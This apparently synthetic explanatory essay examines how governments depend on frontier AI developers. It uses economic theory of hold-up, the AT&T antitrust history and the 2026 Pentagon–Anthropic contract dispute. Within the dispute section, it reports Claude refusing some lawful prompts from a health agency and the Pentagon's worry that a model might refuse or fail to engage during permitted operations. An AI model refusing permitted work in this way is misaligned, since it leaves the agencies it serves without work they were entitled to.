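# Government relations with frontier AI developers as strategic suppliers

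## How a government can depend on a company it regulates

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments buy these models for defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and everyday administration, and the public also expects governments to regulate the developers. A company becomes a strategic supplier when a government needs its product for security or essential functions and cannot quickly replace it. Governments have had strategic suppliers before, such as those of telephones and aircraft. AI models add a further difficulty because the developer can often change the product, restrict it or cut off access to it long after the sale.

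Few companies can build a frontier model. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use the term for the largest general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and exclude the narrower AI that security products have contained for years. They estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems. Public funding is much smaller than private investment. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the private one is about thirty times as large, which leaves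 a wide margin for error.

The state used to pay for the development of military technology and could steer the result. Bowne (2023) observes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial industry funds most AI, for civilian uses, so the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has to attract sellers. The AI executives in Bowne's surveys and interviews did find the department an attractive customer, despite its contract rules.

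### How a model reaches a government, and why it stays

A government can contract directly with an AI developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in July 2025. It can also use the developer's model through a cloud provider such as Oracle or Amazon, which rents out computing, or buy a contractor's product that includes the model. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified military networks as part of the Maven Smart System, a product of the defence software company Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a developer can bargain with the government over terms when it contracts directly. When its model is part of another company's platform, the developer has a commercial agreement with that company, which has a separate contract with the government. The government's contract may not include the restrictions in the developer's agreement.

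A government can find it hard to replace an AI model that its systems and staff rely on. A source close to Palantir calls the swap itself simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but engineers also have to disconnect each integration, and the replacement must pass security reviews before it touches a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. People who have used one model for months also know where it goes wrong, and Kahn worries that they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. When the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems in early 2026, users there warned that replacing it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

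To address part of this dependence, purchasing guidance increasingly calls for control over versions, a right to return to an earlier version, and an evaluation before a new one goes into use. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes the fair objection that such clauses do not determine how the system is designed. A right to leave a supplier is of little use if engineers have built the system around one model.

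### Four roles and nine instruments

A government both buys from a frontier AI developer and regulates it. It usually also promotes its own AI industry, and it may become an owner of the developer.

A government that buys a developer's model wants reliable service and as few usage restrictions as possible, but as a regulator it may want more of them. Usage restrictions are contract terms by which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. Any penalty the government imposes on the developer can also interrupt the government's own service. The government can also use its purchases to regulate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that purchasing rules can make public expectations a condition of selling to the state. This is quick and needs no new statute. Tillipman calls the American version "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate, because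 such agreements bind only the parties who signed them and go through no public deliberation.

A government that promotes its AI industry wants national companies to grow. Segal advises US policymakers to build strong relations with the developers and keep regulation friendly to innovation, but warns that the developers understand their technology better than the regulators do. It is hard to follow this advice without making that problem worse. A government promoting its industry may also favour one national champion, even though as a buyer it would want several sellers. Ownership creates a plainer conflict, because a strict rule can lower the value of the state's own shares. Competitors will also wonder whether the state applies its rules to them equally.

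A state without a domestic frontier developer is weaker in all four roles. It can regulate what companies sell on its territory, but the producing country's government can cut off the supply. Woodward and Rogoyski treat that possibility as a national security vulnerability in itself.

The instruments open to a government are these:

- Contract terms: it writes conditions on price, permitted uses, updates or data into a purchase.
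- Exclusion: it stops agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using a company's products.
- Compulsion: it orders a company to supply, or to put state orders first.
- Export control: it requires a licence before foreigners may receive a model.
- Testing: it evaluates a model, before or after public release.
- Ownership: it takes shares in the developer.
- A second supplier: it pays for an alternative that it can turn to.
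- Public development: it builds a model itself or in partnership with companies.
- Legislation: the legislature sets duties for every developer and powers for the regulator.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows the US government to use debarment and suspension, the ordinary ways of excluding a supplier, only to protect itself and not to punish the supplier. Debarment generally lasts for a fixed period, while suspension lasts as long as an investigation or lawsuit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

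Public development does not necessarily end dependence either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would conduct most of the largest training runs, with better security against espionage and more legitimacy than private companies have. It concedes that this would further concentrate frontier development, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. If only one remained, a ministry dissatisfied with it would have no alternative frontier supplier.

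### Switching cost and hold-up

Switching cost is the money, time and lost capability involved in replacing one supplier with another. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a buyer who will purchase repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. Because contracts often fix only the present price, sellers compete hard for the first sale with low prices, then charge more once the buyer cannot easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff". In their simplest models it does no harm, because the early discount makes up for the higher price later, but they doubt that it usually works out so well. They also cite Oliver Williamson's "fundamental transformation", in which the winner of an open competition gains an advantage over every rival because it controls assets specific to the relationship. When the buyer is a government, a developer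 might ask for lighter regulation or new limits on use, instead of or as well as more money.

Hold-up means using the other party's sunk investment in a relationship to extract better terms. The standard account is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), which credits Victor Goldberg's 1976 analysis of the "hold up" problem in government regulation. In the paper's example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 in running costs. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can take nearly $2,000 a day out of the owner's investment by finding an excuse to cut the rate to just over $3,500, because the owner will still do better by accepting than by leaving.

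If the publisher cannot quickly get another press, the press owner can also claim breakdowns or threaten to pull out, and demand more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues add that such a threat can work even when it is illegal, because the publisher loses heavily in the days before a court acts.

With AI, too, either side can hold up the other. An agency that has built its work around one model is vulnerable if the developer changes its prices or adds restrictions. A developer that has adapted a model to classified networks is vulnerable if the government demands new terms, and the government has powers no publisher has, such as ending a contract for its own convenience. In a dispute, each side will probably call the other's demand a hold-up and its own reasonable. Klein and colleagues offer a partial test by defining opportunism as an unanticipated failure to fulfil the contract. Applying it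 requires knowing what the contract said and what each party could have foreseen.

Their remedies also explain why some of the instruments are on the list. A buyer can own the asset, sign a long contract with penalties, or keep standby capacity that would otherwise not be worth paying for.

### Why a regulator might hold back

Regulatory capture is the usual term for what happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The idea goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. The industry may want subsidies, price-fixing or measures against substitute products, but it most wants control over the entry of rivals, because it would have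 to share a cash subsidy with newcomers. When he wrote, the US airline regulator had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

On this theory, a large AI developer might welcome an expensive licence or security approval that smaller companies cannot afford. The licence could still be a good idea, and Stigler allowed that some regulation does burden an industry. A developer's support for a rule is weak evidence for or against the rule.

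Dependence can produce the same leniency without any capture. Officials may spare a supplier they dislike and owe nothing because they need what it sells. In Government Executive's *Large contractors tough to ban from federal business, watchdog says* (2003), a researcher at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, said that the US government rarely bans companies such as Boeing, which agencies rely on heavily and which had few remaining competitors after mergers. Two months later, the Air Force suspended three Boeing business units over thousands of pages of documents belonging to Boeing's competitor Lockheed Martin. POGO's *Suspension and debarment* reports that the government gave Boeing three waivers during the suspension. This is about what one would expect if the government could not do without Boeing, though both accounts come from one campaigning group and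 concern one company.

Regulatory credibility is the degree to which companies and the public believe a government will apply its stated rules, including to a supplier it needs. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows why sensible policies can lack it. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but also best to protect any houses that are built there. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees. People don't believe it, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The government chooses the best action given that the houses exist, but ignores how the expectation of protection led people to build them. This can happen even if the government has good motives and considers the long term. In the example, the remedy is a law against building on the flood plain.

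Governments can also lose credibility by doing more than their rules allow. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller 1994) compared telecommunications regulation in five countries, including Jamaica and the United Kingdom. Many kinds of procedure worked tolerably as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term private investment did not come, and public ownership was sometimes the only feasible alternative. A supplier therefore has to believe that the state will act on a breach and will otherwise leave the company alone.

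### An invented example

Suppose a ministry uses one AI model every day and has no substitute for it, and the regulator finds a fault in the model. In made-up numbers, suspending the model would prevent harm worth 6 but deprive the state of service worth 10, a net loss of 4. The company can work this out too, so it does not believe the regulator's threat to suspend the model.

Suppose there is also a second supplier whose model offers 80 per cent of the value, with a switching cost of 1. The state then loses 2 in service and 1 in switching, for a net result of 6 − 3 = +3. The company believes the threat and may well repair the fault before the state has to carry it out.

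Put generally, suspension pays when

H > V(1 − q) + s

where H is the harm prevented, V the value of the service, q the share of that value the second supplier can offer, and s the switching cost. With a switching cost of 1, any second model worth more than half the first would do. At 80 per cent of the value, the threat holds until the switching cost reaches 4. This is why a signature on a second contract does not help much by itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, promised never again to be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), and pointed to agreements with eight developers. How much those agreements strengthen the Pentagon's hand depends on how many of the eight models already run, with security approval, where the work is done.

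The example leaves out several problems with having a second supplier. Keeping one costs money. In the defence procurement model of *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, the alternative system is more expensive, and the contracts that cost the government least include a credible threat to stop the developer's production if its costs prove high. The two suppliers may also collude. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* cites theory that splitting production between two bidders gives them strong incentives to do so, unless each is unsure of the other's costs. The second supplier's AI model might also have the same fault as the first's, in which case switching would not avoid the problem.

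The regulator in the example also knows that the harm is worth 6, whereas a real regulator would rely partly on the developer for that estimate. The example covers only one decision. A government with many suppliers might accept a loss of 4 so that the other suppliers believe its later threats, or it might settle for a partial suspension with waivers.

The largest omission in this account is whether the government's threat to leave is justified. If the government can easily switch suppliers, its threat is equally believable whether its demand is fair or unfair. A second supplier therefore protects the government against hold-up by the company, but does nothing to protect the company from unfair demands.

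### Who can demand reasons

That protection has to come from accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes this as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Another body can impose those consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves the sanction to parliament. Openness alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

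A purchase contract is a poor forum by this standard. Tillipman notes that under ordinary US federal contracts, a company in dispute with the government typically has to keep performing and seek relief later. That relief is usually money and may come months or years after the contested use. Many of the AI agreements reportedly fall outside those rules, and their dispute procedures are whatever the parties negotiated. The people the model affects are not parties to the contract. Tillipman grants that constitutional limits on surveillance bind the government whatever a contract says, but enforcing them requires someone to learn of the use and challenge it in court.

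## AT&T and the US Defense Department, 1949 to 1984

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the US telephone network for much of the twentieth century, and the Justice Department twice sued to break up the company. Both times the Pentagon, which depended on AT&T, opposed the Justice Department. The first suit ended in 1956 with the company intact, and the second led to its breakup in 1984.

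In 1956, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98 per cent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The local operating companies bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90 per cent of the market, and Bell Laboratories did the research.

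The military wanted much more from AT&T than telephone service. Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar in the Second World War, and the Bell System later ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should read Western Electric), AT&T also built missiles and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, an air-defence computer network. Western Electric later told its new managers that helping the government with defence and space was one of its two major goals.

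### The first suit

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolising telephone equipment. Since AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric, other manufacturers had hardly anyone to sell to. The department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents.

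In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Labs asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the first suit against AT&T suspended. AT&T's lawyers told the attorney general the same day that preparing for trial was taking executives away from defence projects. Lovett wrote in March to ask for a postponement. A House subcommittee that later investigated found that nobody at the Pentagon had checked whether a trial would interfere with defence work. Greene (1983), the judge in the second suit, drew on the subcommittee's 1959 report in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*.

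According to Greene, the attorney general refused to freeze the case. Watzinger and colleagues write that AT&T did obtain a freeze, which is consistent with the absence of entries in the court file between a discovery order in late 1951 and April 1953. The department may have refused a formal suspension and then not actively pursued the case, though neither source says so.

AT&T tried again when President Eisenhower took office in 1953. That June its general counsel met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. According to the lawyer's memorandum, dated the following March, Brownell wanted some way "to get rid of the case" and suggested that the company look for practices it could give up without really hurting its business. This is the company's account, but the subcommittee believed it and accused Brownell of partiality.

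The Pentagon then asked AT&T to explain why the Pentagon should want the case to end. AT&T drafted its answer as if the Pentagon had written it. About a week later Lovett's successor, Charles Wilson, signed a letter to Brownell that made only two small changes to AT&T's draft. Wilson warned that separating Western Electric would break up the organisation on which critical defence projects relied. He may have been right, since those projects drew on a laboratory and a factory that were used to working together. But the assessment Brownell received under Wilson's signature was AT&T's view of its own importance.

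In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept, and patent licensing was the only large one. The department agreed in December 1955 to negotiate on roughly those terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey approved the settlement on 24 January 1956 without having taken any testimony. The transcript of the approval hearing is six pages long, and Greene found only one substantive question from the judge in it.

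### What the 1956 decree did

The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement between the parties that a court enters as its judgment. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the decree confined AT&T to regulated communications services and Western Electric to equipment for the Bell System, with an exception for government work. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to anyone except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had exchange agreements with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

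The free licensing covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents, and 58 per cent of them had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues used them to study whether free licences lead other companies to invent more. This was easier to study because AT&T was not broken up, so the licensing changed while the structure of the market did not.

They counted how often other companies' later patents cited each Bell patent, since inventors had to cite a patent they built on even if they could use it for free. They compared each Bell patent with others that had the same publication year, the same technology class and the same number of citations in the five years before 1949. Bell might have changed what it patented once the suit began, so they used only patents published before then. They found matches for 4,533 of these, with 70,180 patents in the comparison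 group, and estimated

citations of patent i in year t = α + βₜ × Bellᵢ + year effect + error

where Bellᵢ is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 otherwise, so that βₜ gives the extra citations of Bell patents in year t.

Bell patents and the comparison patents received citations at about the same rate until 1954. Bell patents began to receive more in 1955, by which time companies could have known that free licences were coming. The gap closed in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, inventions building on Bell patents, measured by citations, rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6 per cent among large, older companies.

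The licensing helped inventors in other industries, but it led to no such increase in telecommunications equipment, the market that the suit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's patents in a telephone without paying, but the operating companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made.

Patent examiners add some citations, which makes the measure noisy. History of Computer Communications also questions whether the decree changed much, because AT&T already licensed its patents liberally. Before the decree, however, licensees had to negotiate with AT&T, which is harder for a small company, and pay 1 to 6 per cent of their net sales price. The journal version of the study (2020) reports the same pattern, with a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

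### Did the Pentagon save AT&T in 1956?

There is good evidence that the Pentagon's lobbying helped AT&T survive the first suit. In a ruling in the second suit, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) wrote that the 1956 decree rested at least partly on defence considerations. Watzinger and colleagues attribute AT&T's survival to the lobbying in their introduction, but a few pages later they call the Justice Department's reasons unclear.

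The timing makes it harder to give the Pentagon all the credit. Brownell said in June 1953 that he wanted to be rid of the case, before Wilson's letter arrived in July. Lovett had asked for much less in the middle of a war, and President Truman's attorney general had turned him down. The military needed AT&T about as much in 1952 as in 1953, but the administration had changed.

Eisenhower's antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as possible. He also defended the decree on its merits, arguing that keeping AT&T inside a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices. After AT&T lobbied each commissioner, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, told the Justice Department that it did not consider separating Western Electric from AT&T essential. History of Computer Communications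 adds that the commissioners cut a passage in which a staff lawyer admitted that the FCC did not know whether competition would lower Western Electric's prices. The suit had weaknesses of its own, since California's regulator had found those prices 45 per cent below the average of independent manufacturers.

The new administration would probably have settled the case regardless of what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon's support more likely affected the terms, because it gave Brownell a respectable reason to let AT&T keep Western Electric. This was not quite regulatory capture, since the officials who argued for AT&T did not regulate it.

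### The second suit

The Department of Justice (1974) sued again on 20 November 1974, this time seeking to make AT&T give up its local operating companies as well as Western Electric. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes how the easy settlement of 1956 had damaged the reputation of the department's antitrust lawyers. Attorney General William Saxbe was also anxious to restore confidence in the department after the Watergate scandal. AT&T now also had a determined competitor in MCI, which sold long-distance service but could reach its customers only through AT&T's local exchanges, and complained that AT&T overcharged it for the connection.

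AT&T argued that the 1956 decree ruled out a second suit, but the court disagreed, as History of Computer Communications recounts. The trial opened in January 1981, a few days before Ronald Reagan became president.

In February Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general that command of the country's strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network and that no other network could do the job. At first Weinberger asked only that any settlement leave the essential parts of the network alone, but by April the Pentagon wanted the whole suit dismissed. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) reports that William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, told journalists he would not "fold up my tent and go away" because the Pentagon was concerned.

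In a study that June, the Pentagon argued that somebody had to plan the network as a whole, set common standards and restore lines after an attack or a disaster, and that AT&T did all of this from one end of a call to the other. It thought separate companies would have little incentive to plan together and did not believe that contracts could make up for the lack of incentive. Bolling, an army colonel who worked in military communications, shared many of these worries and expected slower responses and higher costs, but he also thought a competitive market would offer the military new opportunities.

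AT&T then tried to use the study as evidence against the government, so Greene held a hearing on its origins. The technical parts came almost entirely from AT&T. A Pentagon lawyer testified that no federal agency had understood the network before. Nobody on the staff that wrote the study had the skills to verify what AT&T supplied, so the Pentagon had to rely on AT&T to work out how much it needed the company.

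Pentagon staff had also let AT&T, and no other company, comment on the draft study. They gave AT&T the finished study about a week before the Justice Department received it, and told the company it could use the study in court. Greene found nothing wrong with AT&T's help but ruled that the Pentagon staff had acted improperly by cooperating with the government's opponent. He admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon would have held the same opinion without AT&T's help, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study.

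### Why the Justice Department went on

A task force of several Cabinet departments, including Defense and Commerce, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. Commerce officials wanted an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. Reagan did not give the order, and the decision fell to Baxter. The attorney general, William French Smith, and the deputy attorney general had both recused themselves because of past connections with AT&T. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Smith nevertheless backed Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in Justice Department matters.

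Baxter had an economic reason to continue the case. AT&T could use its steady profits from regulated local service to undercut competitors in markets without price regulation. Barnes had dealt with a similar problem in 1956 by keeping AT&T out of those markets. Baxter preferred to split off the local monopoly and let the rest of the company compete.

In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed violations over many years and that AT&T now had to refute it. AT&T's executives began to expect defeat. They also feared a strict bill in the House and wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree prevented. On 8 January 1982 the company agreed to give up its 22 local operating companies, about three-quarters of its assets. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance business, and the 1956 decree's restrictions ended.

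AT&T kept the manufacturer and the laboratories behind its weapons work in both settlements. In 1982 this seems to have had little to do with the Pentagon. AT&T's executives valued those businesses most, and Baxter cared mainly about the local monopoly. The Pentagon had asked in 1981 for a single network under one management, and it lost that. It depended on AT&T at least as much as it had in the 1950s, but it now faced an enforcement chief who wanted to win and a judge who had heard months of evidence.

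Greene also had a power that the judge in 1956 had lacked, because the Tunney Act now required the court to invite public comments on an antitrust settlement and decide whether it served the public interest. The Justice Department and AT&T claimed that the act did not apply, a position Greene said could "most charitably be described as disingenuous". The court received more than 600 comments. Greene demanded changes, and cited the cooperation among the Pentagon, the Justice Department and AT&T since the 1950s as a reason not to leave enforcement to the Justice Department alone.

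The settlement required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Pentagon objected that this body had no guaranteed resources or authority. The Justice Department declined to answer the objection in its court filing, saying the Pentagon was part of the plaintiff, but Greene accepted the objection as a legitimate concern to examine when AT&T submitted its reorganisation plan.

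The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, US inventors filed 19 per cent more telecommunications patents a year (95 per cent confidence interval, 7 to 31 per cent). Bell's patenting fell by about 24 per cent, but its number of important patents did not fall. The share of equipment that the Bell companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, so the breakup opened the equipment market, which free patents had not done. Customers paid more for local calls and were less satisfied with the service. Patent counts do not measure how quickly the new companies could restore a military line in an emergency, which the Pentagon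 had warned about.

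## The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and how it ended

The Pentagon, which had twice tried to protect AT&T from the Justice Department, ordered the removal of one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, in February 2026 after the two failed to agree on what the military could do with the company's AI model Claude. The fullest record of the dispute comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and many of these facts come from sworn statements by the company's executives, but the government had the chance to contest them and did not.

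### The agreement and the new demand

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of its work. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

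Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for its commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

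In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all AI suppliers, with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email from December until 4 March.

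### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for the work, given how grave a mistake would be. That objection could allow a more reliable model to do the work later.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people that analysts would never have time to combine. If AI can combine them, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

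Amodei presented both restrictions as advice from the people who knew how the model failed, and told the Pentagon that Anthropic was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also had a moral reason for keeping the restrictions, since it held that giving them up would contradict its founding purpose.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. A company trying to exploit the difficulty of switching would be unlikely to make that offer. But the move would take months even with Anthropic's help, so the Pentagon could not quickly escape a disagreement over terms by changing suppliers.

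### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to an Associated Press report in The Durango Herald. It objected to a private company having a say in the matter. People can reasonably disagree about whether many uses count as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considered it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a vendor, and said the military has its own standards and procedures for deciding how to use a tool it has bought.

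This is a serious argument. The military, unlike Anthropic's executives, answers to an elected president and to Congress. If every supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, an officer planning an operation would have to know the contract terms for each piece of software involved, and those terms might conflict.

Michael gave an example in a sworn statement. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander with minutes to decide could not responsibly plan around such a call, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility, and Lin describes it as an offer to permit exceptions.

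The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would follow instructions. An AI company can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model then refuses them without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the contract clearly allowed it.

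The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found these worries reasonable when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, so a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Even Lawfare, a legal publication that considered the government's actions unlawful, granted that Claude raised some real concerns about its vendor's reliability.

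Anthropic responded to both incidents. The health agency was using the commercial model, which lacked the adjustments made for Claude Gov, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. The record does not establish what the executive had questioned about it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new Claude model before deploying it, including with prompts that imitate real tasks. These tests should catch common refusals but could miss a rare one.

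The Pentagon's technical case weakened considerably in the California court. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's executives testified that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to contradict them. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The Pentagon was left with its distrust of Anthropic and its argument about who should decide.

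### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors that had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

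Until then, the two sides had bargained as any supplier and customer might. Anthropic wanted to keep terms the Pentagon had accepted, and the Pentagon wanted new ones. An ordinary customer can only threaten to take its business elsewhere, but Hegseth also threatened to drive away Anthropic's other customers or to take the product on the Pentagon's terms. Because Anthropic had already spent years on vetting and on models for this market, the threat resembles the hold-up that Klein and colleagues described. Hegseth thought Anthropic was holding up the Pentagon, and wrote three days later that the company's ideology would never hold American forces "hostage".

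### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Title I, the part Hegseth probably had in mind, gives the president several powers over companies.

The most familiar power is priority, which lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work. For Anthropic, this would have meant serving the Pentagon first, with the same product that other customers receive. The government regularly uses this power, including for software, but it would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and wanted different terms.

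The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. The government used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has rarely used the allocation power since, so the limits of that power are unclear.

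The government would argue that these powers let it remove the usage restrictions from Anthropic's contract, because Claude would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

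An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, notes that some agencies believe they can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make, but the act does not clearly grant that power. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast authority under ambiguous statutes. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

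Retraining would also raise a free speech problem. If a company makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to undo them might force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled this. Rozenshtein's nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI had to rely on a procedural law that fills gaps in other statutes, so the Pentagon would have started with a stronger case.

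An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. The administration's other uses of the act in 2026 were much more conventional. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June President Trump invoked a section on voluntary agreements to help companies deal with bottlenecks in making munitions. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes another determination, which authorised purchases and financial support for petroleum production and refining.

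Hegseth may not have needed to win in court. The act carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest while asking a judge to block the order. The threat did not change what Anthropic did, but Rozenshtein suggests that the uncertainty may have been deliberate, because a threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behavior.

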